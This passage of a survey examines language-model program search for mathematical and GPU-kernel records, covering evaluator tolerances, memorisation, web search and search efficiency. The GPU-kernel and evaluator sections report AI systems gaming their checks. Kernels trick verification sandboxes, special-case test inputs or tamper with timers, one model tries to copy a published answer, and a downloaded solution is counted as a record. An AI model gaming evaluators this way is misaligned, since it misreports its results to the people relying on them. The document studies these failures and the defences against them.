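which is about S + 15.6ε. The same steps in reverse turn any packing that the evaluator accepts into a valid one, so a tolerance can never raise the maximum score by more than this.

| Gap or tolerance | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| From Friedman's 2.634 to AlphaEvolve | 0.0019 |
| From AlphaEvolve to 2.635983 | 0.00012 |
| Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | up to 0.0000156 |
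| From 2.635977 to 2.635983 | 0.000006 |
| Tolerance of 10⁻⁷ | up to 0.0000016 |
| Tolerance of 10⁻¹² | up to 0.000000000016 |

The first two gaps are too large for a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ to explain, so both improvements were real. The score of 2.635977 comes from a discussion on the project page of OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. It differs from 2.635983 by less than a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ can add to a score, so ranking scores this close requires knowing how each evaluator worked. Jeong and colleagues used a tolerance of 10⁻¹², so overlaps added practically nothing to their score of 2.635983.

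Tolerances matter even more on a related problem with 21 circles in a rectangle. *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 2.36583213 for AlphaEvolve and 2.36583239 for its own best result, a difference of 0.00000026. Adding half of a 10⁻⁷ tolerance to each of the 21 radii would raise the score by about four times that difference.

Berthold and colleagues took unusual care over this because some of their improvements on packing problems were about as small as a typical tolerance. They ran their software with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ and made the constraints slightly stricter than the problem requires. They then adjusted each solution in high-precision arithmetic until it passed a check with zero tolerance. This does not prove that the packing is valid, since the final check still uses ordinary rounded numbers.

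### ShinkaEvolve

Lange and colleagues designed ShinkaEvolve to need far fewer programs than AlphaEvolve, which typically tries thousands. It passed AlphaEvolve's score on the circle problem within 150. Three additions to the usual cycle are meant to save samples:

- Before running a new program, the system compares its code with the programs it already has. If the code is very similar to an existing program, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the system can reject the program without running it.
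- Several language models take turns writing programs. The system gradually shifts towards the models whose programs improve most on their parents.
- At regular intervals, a language model summarises what has worked so far, and its advice goes into later prompts.

The winning program starts by arranging the circles in a spiral, with some placed in the corners and along the edges. It then improves the arrangement with SLSQP, a standard method for optimisation under constraints available in the Python library SciPy. To avoid getting stuck, it also moves single circles and rotates whole rings at random, and sometimes temporarily accepts a worse packing.

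As with FunSearch, the record score and the gradual improvement during the run suggest that the models did not recall a finished packing. The program also starts from a spiral rather than a list of coordinates, though its components are all well known. Berthold and colleagues mention that an OpenEvolve run on AlphaEvolve's problems also ended up using SLSQP. This overlap is little evidence of copying, because SLSQP is an obvious choice for this kind of problem.

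### Published answers in training text and prompts

ShinkaEvolve is open source, and the paper prints the winning program in full. Models trained since late 2025 may well have learned from that program, or from the many projects that use the same problem. Such a model would not have to memorise the 78 numbers that describe the packing, because a program of this kind can find them again in a short run.

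HELIX offers some evidence that a model doesn't need such knowledge. Su and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family. DeepSeek released the family in January 2025, four months before AlphaEvolve's result, so the original model cannot have learned AlphaEvolve's packing or ShinkaEvolve's program. HELIX trains the model further during the search, by rewarding it for better programs, and shows it earlier solutions with their scores. The score of 2.63598308 is fairly strong evidence that the model did not memorise the record, provided that the problem description in the prompt contained no useful hints.

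SeaEvo requires the language model to describe its strategy in words before it writes a program, and tracks which strategies have stopped improving. The task prompt includes AlphaEvolve's result of 2.635 and hints that good packings often have hexagonal patterns, that circles can form layers, that a mixture of sizes can use space better, and that perfect symmetry may not be best. The last hint steers the model away from the five-by-five grid.

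The prompt also includes an instruction to write a program that puts each circle in a specific position, "rather than an iterative search algorithm". This is unfortunate for a test of discovery, because a program that lists positions is the easiest way to reproduce a remembered packing, and ShinkaEvolve succeeded through iterative search.

Even with the target and the hints, the systems did not always reach the record. Luo and colleagues ran each system three times for 100 rounds. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, ShinkaEvolve averaged 2.5204, and adding SeaEvo raised the average to 2.6297, with a best score of 2.6353. GEPA, a different system run with another model, scored at most 2.5414, which matches the score of the grid with one extra circle to four decimals. Some variants of SeaEvo reached 2.6360, the record rounded to four decimals, at an average cost of under a dollar per run.

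These comparisons measure what the search method adds to the hints, but not how much the hints themselves help, because every run included the target. Telling AlphaEvolve the target size in the Nikodym problem led to much better constructions, so the hints could also have a large effect here.

### Web search inside the cycle

EvoDuet lets the system look for help online while it is working. It adds these steps to OpenEvolve's usual cycle:

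1. The language model reviews the current program and earlier results, and lists what it still needs to know.
2. It decides whether to search the web, reuse documents from earlier searches, or continue without documents.
3. If it searches, it writes a query, reads up to five results and predicts the score that each document would lead to. It does this three times, refining the query each time.
4. The three documents with the highest predictions go into the prompt for the next program.
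5. The system stores the new program's score alongside the documents.

Jeong and colleagues published the logs of one run on the 26-circle problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The starting program scored 1.390. In the first round, the model searched for the coordinates of a packing whose radii sum to 2.635977 so that, according to the log, "the next program can use a verified solution directly". The search returned pages including the OpenEvolve discussion and the paper by Berthold and colleagues, but no coordinates. The model then wrote its own program, which used SLSQP to place the circles and linear programming to choose the radii. This program scored 2.628.

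By the third round, the model was looking online for the record to ten decimal places and for a specific program file from ThetaEvolve, a system that also trains its model during the search. It never obtained the file. In the seventh round, its own program reached 2.635983. The final program contains no coordinates from the web and downloads nothing.

The model clearly tried to copy the answer, although nobody could tell this from the final program alone. Judging from the logs, it probably failed only because the search engine did not return the right page. The search still gave it the target value, the names of successful systems and descriptions of suitable methods, so this was not independent rediscovery either.

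Whether web search helped depended on the model. These are average scores with one new program per round:

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.0995 | 2.6313 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 2.6360 | 2.6356 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 2.6360 | 2.6360 |

The two stronger models reached the record without web search. They may have known enough about the problem from their training text, or they may be good at writing optimisation programs. They were not completely reliable, though. When GPT-5.6-Luna wrote eight programs per round without web search, its average fell to 2.3246, which is consistent with three runs reaching the record and one never improving on the starting program.

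Web search greatly improved the results of Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, on the 26-circle problem, although it made the model's results worse on average across all 21 tasks in the study. Search may have helped here because so many web pages discuss this exact problem and how to solve it.

Jeong and colleagues also tested giving the system well-chosen documents from the start. They showed Claude Opus 5 the best published program and asked it to find web pages that explained the program's advantages. With these documents, Qwen3.5-9B closed 80 per cent of the gap between the starting score and the record, compared with 57 per cent without any. GPT-5.6-Luna closed the whole gap in both cases.

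### How EvoDuet used what it found

The study classifies how GPT-5.6-Luna used documents in 82 runs across the 21 tasks. A run can fall into several categories.

| Use of documents | Runs |
|---|---|
| Applied a method from a document | 55 |
| Used a published score or construction as a guide | 40 |
| Followed a promising document to a much worse program | 29 |
| Looked up software documentation | 27 |
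| Adapted an idea from another field | 13 |
| Reused a published solution | 6 |

Most of these counts come from automatic rules, which can overstate how much a document mattered. For example, one rule counts a method as applied whenever a search for methods found a promising page and the next program set a new best score for the run, even if the model didn't use the page. The count for published solutions is more reliable because the researchers checked those cases by hand.

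Checks for copying were run after the experiments had finished. One flagged new code containing at least three long numbers that also appeared together on a page the model had just retrieved. Another flagged programs that downloaded files. These checks reveal copying but do not prevent it, and the evaluator gave copied solutions full credit.

In one case, this affected a claimed record on the Erdős minimum overlap problem, where lower scores are better. EvoDuet's reported score of 0.380859 beat the earlier program's 0.380868, but the winning program downloaded and used a published solution. The best program from the same run that downloaded nothing scored 0.381004, which is not a record. Jeong and colleagues disclose this but still count the task among the eight on which they report beating the previous best score. Running programs without internet access during evaluation would have prevented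 the download, though the model could still have copied numbers into its code.

### Solving the problem without a language model

Berthold and colleagues used conventional optimisation software on packing problems. They gave the constraints for the circles, written much as they are above, to two general-purpose solvers, SCIP and FICO Xpress. The solvers divide the possible solutions into regions and calculate a limit on how good any solution in each region could be, so they can discard many regions without searching them in detail. A typical run first tried many random starting points for up to 5,000 seconds, then searched more systematically for up to 10,000 seconds.

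The researchers found new best-known solutions to several packing problems, including some with circles, without writing a special algorithm for circles. They had already improved on some of AlphaEvolve's packing results in an earlier study. Like AlphaTensor, the solvers learned nothing from published text, so these results show that standard optimisation alone can set records on this kind of problem.

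It also makes AlphaEvolve's original result look less remarkable. Beating 2.634 in May 2025 was a discovery, but not necessarily a difficult one, since a record in an online collection may stand only because nobody has applied modern software to the problem.

Matching 2.635983 is now much weaker evidence of discovery. The answer may come from training text, the prompt or a web page, and a capable model can also find it by writing a short program that uses SLSQP. The problem is still useful for comparing how quickly systems reach a good score, especially with weaker models, as long as every system receives the same information.

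Replacing the square with a 0.9 by 1.1 rectangle would make the problem a better test of memory, and it requires changing only one number in the model that Berthold and colleagues use. Probably nobody has published the best packing of 26 circles for that rectangle, and a conventional solver could provide a score to compare against. A system that did equally well on the rectangle could not be relying on a memorised packing, but it could still be relying on a memorised program, because ShinkaEvolve's method would need only minor changes to work there.

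## GPU kernels: high scores caused by faulty evaluators

A loose tolerance can raise a score on the circle problem only slightly, but on other problems a faulty evaluator can make a worthless program appear to set a record. Some of the best-documented cases involve GPU kernels, where the score is the program's speed.

### Why speed looks like an ideal objective

A graphics processing unit (GPU) does a huge number of simple calculations at once. A kernel is a low-level program that runs on a GPU and performs an operation such as multiplying two matrices. Most AI researchers use PyTorch, a software library that calls ready-made kernels one after another. A custom kernel can be faster, for instance because it combines several steps without storing the intermediate results, but few people have the skills to write one.

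Running time seems ideal for scored program search. It is a number with many levels, a computer can measure it, and any saving is worth money. PyTorch also supplies correct answers to compare with. A typical evaluator gives the same random inputs to PyTorch and to the candidate program, checks that the outputs agree within a tolerance, and returns

speed-up = PyTorch's time / candidate's time.

An evaluator for GPU kernels is harder to get right than one for cap sets. It has to determine from a few tests whether a program is correct on every input, and the program it is timing may be able to interfere with the test.

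### Gains that held up at Google

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to four engineering problems at Google. One was assigning jobs to machines in data centres. A machine that runs out of memory while its processors are still free can't take more work, which leaves those processors stranded. AlphaEvolve improved the rule that ranks the machines. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processors and a share m of its free memory, the new rule is

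score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and higher scores are better. The last two terms add up to the least when c = m, so the rule favours machines on which the job uses both resources evenly. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 8 processors and 5 gigabytes free scores −4.56, because the job would leave it with six processors and only one gigabyte.

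The search used a simulator built on past workloads. The team then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen and introduced it across Google's data centres. They measured that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. The rule can't assign a job to an unsuitable machine, because it only ranks machines that another part of the system has already approved.

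AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and AlphaEvolve improved the rule for choosing the tile sizes. This changes the order of the work but not the mathematical operation. The team collected matrix sizes from the kernel's users, used half of them in the search and kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

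On a third problem, AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for language models, and made it 32 per cent faster. The evaluator compared outputs on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs.

The fourth result was a small simplification of a circuit in Google's AI chips. The chip designers confirmed that it was correct, but standard design software independently found the same simplification at a later stage. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported further gains, including 20 per cent less redundant writing in Google's Spanner database, but did not explain how they had checked them.

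### Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer

CUDA is the platform for programming GPUs made by NVIDIA. On 20 February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes CUDA kernels, which Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe in four stages:

1. A language model rewrites a piece of PyTorch code as a simpler function.
2. It translates the function into a CUDA kernel, and corrects the kernel using error messages.
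3. The system searches for faster versions. Each prompt shows up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and several language models propose new ones.
4. The system stores successful kernels in an archive and shows related ones to the models when they work on other tasks.

The team tested the system on KernelBench, a standard set of 250 tasks, and reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of them. It reported a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186 tasks, and speed-ups of 50 times or more on a few. The company also advertised kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch for common operations.

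Speed-ups this large are possible. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix, one of the tasks with a reported speed-up above 50, only requires rescaling the rows or columns of the other matrix. If the reference program runs a full matrix multiplication instead, a kernel that only rescales can be far faster.

Sakana AI had published its kernels, so outsiders could examine them. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) reports that a Twitter user looked at some of them and that some turned out to be bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) adds that third-party analysis had failed to confirm the claimed speed-ups.

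Within days, Sakana AI admitted that its system could "find ways to trick the verification sandbox". A memory fault in the evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and the system had found other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. The company had already discarded some early results because kernels were reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run, but fixing that fault had not prevented the others. It apologised, said it had strengthened the evaluator and promised a revised paper.

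Scored program search makes such faults worse. A kernel that skips the work will usually be faster than any that does it, so it rises to the top of the ranking and becomes an example in later prompts. Even if only one in a thousand attempts exploits the fault, the selection rule will keep that attempt and later ones will build on it.

### A stricter benchmark

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) presented the company's new benchmark, robust-kbench. The evaluation organisation METR had found problems with about 40 KernelBench tasks, such as inefficient reference programs and outputs that barely varied. Lange and colleagues ran their new system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13×. When they left out the exploitable tasks, the average fell to 1.49×. Some kernels that passed KernelBench's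 checks had fake speed-ups of 50× to 120×.

The new benchmark tests each kernel with several input settings and starting states, and measures its speed in more than one way. The system achieved speed-ups of up to 2.5 times on these tasks. On input sizes that the search had not used, kernels for two simple operations lost speed relative to PyTorch, but one for a more complex network kept its advantage.

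### Loopholes in mathematical evaluators

AlphaEvolve found similar loopholes in the study of 67 mathematical problems. Georgiev and colleagues describe evaluators that checked a condition, such as a function being positive, only at sample points, although it had to hold everywhere. For example, an evaluator might check that a function is positive at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) would pass because it equals 1 at all eleven points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

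More sample points make such failures less likely but can't exclude them, because a function can oscillate between any set of samples. Failures can be excluded if the function's slope has a known limit. If the slope is never steeper than L and the sample points are a distance h apart, every point in the interval lies within h/2 of a sample, so a value of at least Lh/2 at every sample guarantees that the function is never negative. In the example, L is 20π and h is 0.1, so the value at every sample would need to be at least π, and the function doesn't meet this condition.

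Another problem was to find a polygon in which every corner is the same distance from four other corners. Tao recounts in *math discovery at scale* that the first evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal. This allows degenerate solutions, because points crowded close together are all nearly the same distance from any other point. Where a setup relied on a cheap language model, AlphaEvolve also exploited the model's unreliable answers, so a language model used to catch cheating could be exploited too.

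### How often kernels exploit their tests

The best figure for how often searching agents exploit an evaluator comes from NVIDIA. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) ran groups of agents on 235 kernel problems, and each group could build on the previous group's valid solutions. The researchers' checks flagged 14.5 per cent of submissions for exploiting the evaluator. Some hid work from the timer, some returned a stored answer during the timed runs, and some tampered with the measurement itself. The figure includes only the exploits that the checks caught, so the true rate could be higher. It does not measure how many published records are false.

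Exploits also appear without search. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used plain sampling, with five attempts per task. One task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for inputs of the test size and returned them unchanged, giving a reported 374-fold speed-up.

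Zhang and colleagues added tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs, which affected the results on 14 per cent of the tasks. Some kernels failed these tests because of ordinary numerical errors rather than exploits. They also corrected an unfair comparison. KernelBench had run PyTorch without a hardware feature for fast matrix multiplication, which can be switched on with one line of code. With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch's on average.

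The condition for discovery is E(run(p)) > b. The ReLU kernel made the score, E, too high, while the slow version of PyTorch made the value to beat, b, too low. The slow version of PyTorch had the larger overall effect, although the kernels it favoured could be correct. GPT-5.5 can still write faster kernels than PyTorch. With a lower-precision number format, for which PyTorch already uses the fast hardware, it achieved an average speed-up of 1.63 on tasks that combine several operations.

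Two other papers from 2026 report individual cases. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, agents reported speed-ups above 1,000× because a kernel could return stored outputs after its first run. The researchers added rules against this to every agent's prompt, but a prompt cannot enforce them. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, two kernels passed KernelBench's correctness check without doing the work. The check allows errors of up to 0.01 in lower-precision formats, so a kernel that outputs only zeros can pass if every correct value is within 0.01 of zero.

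### Defences

An evaluator can check AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication methods with exact arithmetic, which removes the need for a tolerance. This isn't practical for most kernels, because GPUs round nearly every number, so a correct kernel's output can differ slightly from PyTorch's.

A second checker, written separately, is unlikely to have the same fault as the first. It also needs to run where the candidate program can't interfere with it. Language models can help by reading the code, but those in the robust-kbench study judged correctly whether kernels had particular kinds of error only 73 to 82 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues had two models inspect 453 kernels that had passed the stricter tests and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review found two of these were legitimate.

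Held-out inputs reveal an error only if they differ from the scored inputs in a way that triggers it. The ReLU kernel used a correct method for every input size except the original, so testing it on new sizes would have found nothing wrong. Negative numbers at the original size exposed the error. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a system that learns which hidden tests its programs fail can adapt to those tests without fixing the underlying error. Held-out inputs should therefore stay out of the score until the run has ended.

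Lin and colleagues also calculate the shortest time the hardware could take to do each task. The GPU they used can move at most 8 terabytes per second to and from its memory, so a kernel that has to move 8 gigabytes needs at least a millisecond. A faster time is a reason to inspect the kernel, though it may be legitimate, because the calculation ignores shortcuts that depend on the input values. Proven bounds can be used the same way in mathematics, since a claimed record that goes beyond one must be wrong.

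Formal proof is the strongest defence because it covers every case, but it applies only to the exact statement that someone has formalised, and it is not always available. Georgiev and colleagues could compare the formula for the size of the three-dimensional Kakeya sets with the actual sizes for several primes, and then obtain a Lean proof. In four dimensions, there was no exact formula to compare and the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand.

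### Correctness before novelty

An apparent record may be an error, so researchers need to check that a result is correct before they ask whether it is new. Otherwise, a false record's absence from the literature can look like strong evidence against memorisation, when it is absent only because nobody could have achieved it.

A correct kernel may still contain nothing new. Beating PyTorch, like beating best fit in bin packing, doesn't mean beating every published program. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes kernels that only call the standard operation they were supposed to replace. Their outputs are correct on any input, so hidden tests can't detect them. The researchers had to analyse the code, using a language model as a judge and a program that checks which parts of the code can run.

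## How much the search adds to what the model already knows

Once a result has passed the checks for correctness, repeating the work without feedback can help show where the result came from. If plain sampling, which keeps the best of many independent answers, scores as well as program search with feedback on the same budget, the search added little. The result then comes more from what the model learned in training, or from the people who chose the starting program, the hints and the evaluator.

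Suppose each independent answer succeeds with probability p. The chance that at least one of N answers succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a model succeeds on average once in 25,600 attempts, 25,600 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If all of them fail, the success rate is probably below 3 in 25,600, or about 1 in 8,500. Failure therefore only puts an upper limit on how often the model produces the answer from that prompt.

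Feedback helps most when a result takes several steps. Suppose a record needs four improvements in a row, and the model finds the next one in 1 per cent of its attempts. A search that keeps every improvement needs about 400 attempts. If the steps are independent, the chance that a single answer contains all four is 1 in 100 million.

### Three ways to spend a budget

Plain sampling keeps the prompt and the model's parameters fixed. Evolutionary search, the usual form of scored program search, changes the prompt by adding earlier programs. A third approach also changes the parameters during the run by training the model on the results of its earlier attempts at the problem.

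Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, built a simplified, open version of AlphaEvolve that can train its model in this way. Each step has five parts:

1. The system picks 32 programs from a database that can hold 10,000.
2. The model writes 16 edited versions of each, or 512 in all.
3. The evaluator scores them. A reply without edits scores −0.4, edits that change nothing score −0.3, a program that produces no solution scores −0.2, and an invalid solution scores −0.1.
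4. The system turns the scores into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters.
5. The new programs go into the database.

There is also a penalty for duplicating any program in the database. Without it, the model could earn a high reward by repeating the best program so far.

Scores near a record are often so close together that they give the training little to work with, so for some problems the system stretches them. If lower scores are better, the reward for a score s is

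3 × ((U − s)/(U − L))^α,

where people choose U, L and α, and the fraction stays between 0 and 1. On one autocorrelation problem, Wang and colleagues used U = 3.2, L = 1.4557 and α = 3. A score of 1.6 then earns about 2.32 and a score of 1.5 earns about 2.78. With α = 1, the difference would be 0.17 instead of 0.46.

The training method is GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. It compares each program's reward with the average for the 16 programs written from the same prompt, then makes the tokens in above-average programs more likely and those in below-average programs less likely.

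Training helped a small model much more than a larger one. On the 26-circle problem, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 2.099 without training and 2.350 with it. A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 2.6354 without training and 2.6360 with it, so it nearly matched the record either way. With training, the larger model beat ShinkaEvolve's score by only 0.00000025.

ThetaEvolve set its other record on the autocorrelation problem where the goal is the lowest possible peak. It started from AlphaEvolve's published solution and improved the result from 1.503164 to 1.503133. Without that solution, it reached 1.5068, which was still better than the best human result of 1.5097.

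Wang and colleagues used the small model they had trained on circles to work on other problems, without further training. On average it did better than the original model, so it had apparently learned something general about improving programs. Rewarding the model only for correctly formatted edits did not produce this gain. Training that always started from the same program gave worse results than using the database with no training.

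### TTT-Discover

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call their method TTT-Discover, short for "test-time training to discover". It uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a run costs about $500. In each of 50 steps, the method picks eight earlier solutions, has the model write 64 new programs from each, scores them and updates the model's parameters. A run produces 25,600 programs.

The system picks the solutions s with the highest values of

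Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T)/(1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best reward among the programs written from s, and P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher. T is the total number of expansions so far, and n(s) is the number of expansions of s and its descendants. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which favours good solutions that the search has rarely used.

The reward is proportional to the score, or to one divided by it where lower is better, and invalid solutions get zero.

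Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent program. TTT-Discover therefore gives program i, with reward Rᵢ, the weight

wᵢ = exp(βRᵢ) / average of exp(βRⱼ),

where the average covers the programs written from the same solution. Training makes a program more likely if wᵢ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1, with an added penalty for moving too far from the original model. As *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) notes, this objective approaches the average reward as β approaches zero, and the maximum as β grows.

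Suppose four programs earn rewards of 0, 2, 2 and 3. The average is 1.75, so ordinary reinforcement learning would make the last three more likely. With β = 2, the weights are about 0.01, 0.43, 0.43 and 3.14, and only the best program becomes more likely. The system adjusts β during the run, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one has little effect once improvements become tiny. The update uses LoRA, which changes only a small set of added parameters.

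### Where plain sampling kept up

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried. They compare TTT-Discover with plain sampling from the same model, using 25,600 programs for each method. On some problems they also ran OpenEvolve.

| Problem | Plain sampling | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 | 0.380927 |
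| Lowest peak of an autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.5100 | 1.5072 | 1.5029 | 1.5097 |
| Flatness of an autocorrelation (higher is better) | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 | 0.9015 |
| GPU kernel, in microseconds (lower is better) | 5,390 | – | 1,161 | 1,371 |
| Production planning contest, in millions of points (higher is better) | 772.4 | – | 848.4 | 847.7 |
| Removing noise from gene data (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

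The most surprising result is in the first row, where plain sampling beat AlphaEvolve's record of 0.380924 on the Erdős problem. The problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between members of the two groups occurs too often. OpenEvolve did not beat the record, but the comparison is unfair to it because its prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of room before finishing its answer.

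Plain sampling gives the language model no feedback, but on the mathematical problems each program could still run its own search for up to ten minutes. The model only had to write a good optimisation program, and it could probably already use the standard techniques.

The kernel problem was very different. The task was to speed up an operation used in AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the best kernel from plain sampling took almost four times as long as the best human one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran the method without training, without reuse of earlier programs, and without either:

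| Training | Reuse of earlier programs | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes | No | 5,274 |
| No | No | 5,352 |

Training alone barely helped. Reusing earlier programs cut the time by more than half, and adding training cut it by another 42 per cent. Each result comes from a single run, but the differences are large. The model could not write the fastest kernel from the problem description alone, which is good evidence that it hadn't memorised that kernel in a form the prompt could bring out.

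The model still relied on known methods. On the lowest-peak problem, most of the improvement from 1.510 to 1.504 came from linear programming, following ideas in an earlier paper by human researchers. TTT-Discover then reached the record by finding a way to concentrate on the constraints that mattered most.

### Counting tokens instead of programs

Comparing evolutionary search with plain sampling on equal numbers of programs favours evolutionary search, because its prompts contain earlier programs and use more tokens. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, using 600 runs with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. They ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each combination, and drew 8,000 independent programs per task for comparison. Each program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens with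 evolutionary search and 4,100 to 6,000 with plain sampling.

With equal numbers of tokens, evolutionary search led plain sampling by 5 per cent or less in 11 of the 15 combinations and trailed it slightly in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn triangle problem, it led by 23 to 28 per cent. The goal in that problem is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

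On a task about scheduling 300 transactions, evolutionary search produced a program that got an invalid score of five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. After Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, the search's advantage on that task fell to between 2 and 4 per cent.

Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage of evolutionary search is often an artefact of how researchers count. In their own figures, however, the method of counting seems to have a smaller effect. With the faulty programs excluded, the average advantage was 9 per cent for equal numbers of programs and 7 per cent for equal numbers of tokens. Plain sampling got about six times as many attempts in the second comparison, but the extra attempts didn't help much because its scores had nearly stopped rising. Evolutionary search was still improving when the comparison ended, so its lead would probably have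 grown with a larger budget.

A margin of a few per cent can also decide whether a result is a discovery. On the 26-circle problem, two of the three systems scored about 4 per cent higher than plain sampling. If they had reached 2.636, plain sampling would have scored about 2.53, roughly the same as a simple grid with one extra circle.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, measured the value of feedback separately from the value of an archive of earlier programs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 40 hard optimisation problems from past AtCoder programming contests, with a budget of 600,000 tokens, or about four dollars, per problem.

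| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, in the researchers' own version | 27 | 1,402 |
| Repeated refinement | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |

Repeated refinement revises one program for up to six turns, using its scores and error messages, and then starts again from the problem description. FlashEvolve, the researchers' own system, usually starts later attempts from the best program so far. Both clearly beat plain sampling, but ShinkaEvolve did not. So feedback was useful on these problems, while the archive took up tokens that the system could have used for more attempts.

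On another set of 36 optimisation problems and on ten recent contests, FlashEvolve's lead over plain sampling was too small to rule out chance. The budget of 600,000 tokens is also far smaller than the 28 to 48 million in the study by Oved and colleagues.

*Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives less credit during the search to improvements that use more tokens. In 13 of 16 tests, it matched the final score of the strongest competing system using at most half the budget.

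### Thirty search strategies

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 search strategies using more than 3.1 million programs. Each strategy was tested with four models, of 3 to 120 billion parameters, on three problems: circle packing, the Heilbronn triangle problem and the flatness of an autocorrelation. Within each of the 12 combinations of model and problem, all strategies had the same number of programs per run, from 160 to 1,600 depending on the combination.

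The baseline always edits the best program so far, so unlike plain sampling, it uses feedback at every step. Gupta and colleagues ran it 30 or 100 times per combination to measure how much luck affects the result, and ran each of the other strategies five times.

No strategy was reliably better than this baseline. The most successful one edited a random earlier program 20 per cent of the time and the best program otherwise. Its advantage had a p-value of 0.023, which rose to 0.678 after correcting for the number of strategies tested. The full OpenEvolve method came last, and simpler versions of it often did better.

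The study ran each strategy only five times, so it could have missed modest improvements. Every strategy also received feedback, so the study can't show whether feedback is necessary. Still, the results suggest that islands and elaborate selection rules explain little of these systems' success, and that OpenEvolve may be a weak baseline for judging other systems.

Gupta and colleagues got better results by starting several strategies and dropping the weakest runs along the way. A run's score at the halfway point predicted its final rank well. The best version averaged 85.75 per cent of the target scores, compared with 84.35 per cent for the baseline.

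### An agent that directs its own search

Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared AgentDiscover, a system in which the model itself decides which earlier attempts to build on, with other systems at equal cost. All the systems used Claude Opus 5 and worked on a task set by Anthropic, speeding up a program on a simulated processor.

| System | Processor cycles after $25 | Processor cycles after $118 |
|---|---|---|
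| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 960 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,098 |
| CORAL, which also uses agents | 1,257 | 1,148 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,156 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,174 |

AgentDiscover also matched or beat four other systems on 11 mathematical and engineering tasks, with the same model and at most 100 submitted programs. That limit favours AgentDiscover, because its agent can run experiments before submitting a program. These comparisons show that the search method can matter a great deal with a strong model, but they don't include plain sampling.

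Letting the agent direct the search also makes it harder to separate what the search adds from what the model already knows. Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out that classical search algorithms are well documented in the text that models learn from. In three of eight sessions they examined, the agent asked the database for the best program for each idea, which is the selection rule of MAP-Elites. The agent probably knew this rule from training, whereas in AlphaEvolve people supplied it.

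AgentDiscover lowered the record for the lowest peak in the autocorrelation problem to 1.50274. Web search was on for that task, so the agent could have looked up published solutions. The record is a discovery by the definition used here, but it is weak evidence about what the model could have found alone.

### When the first idea was the best

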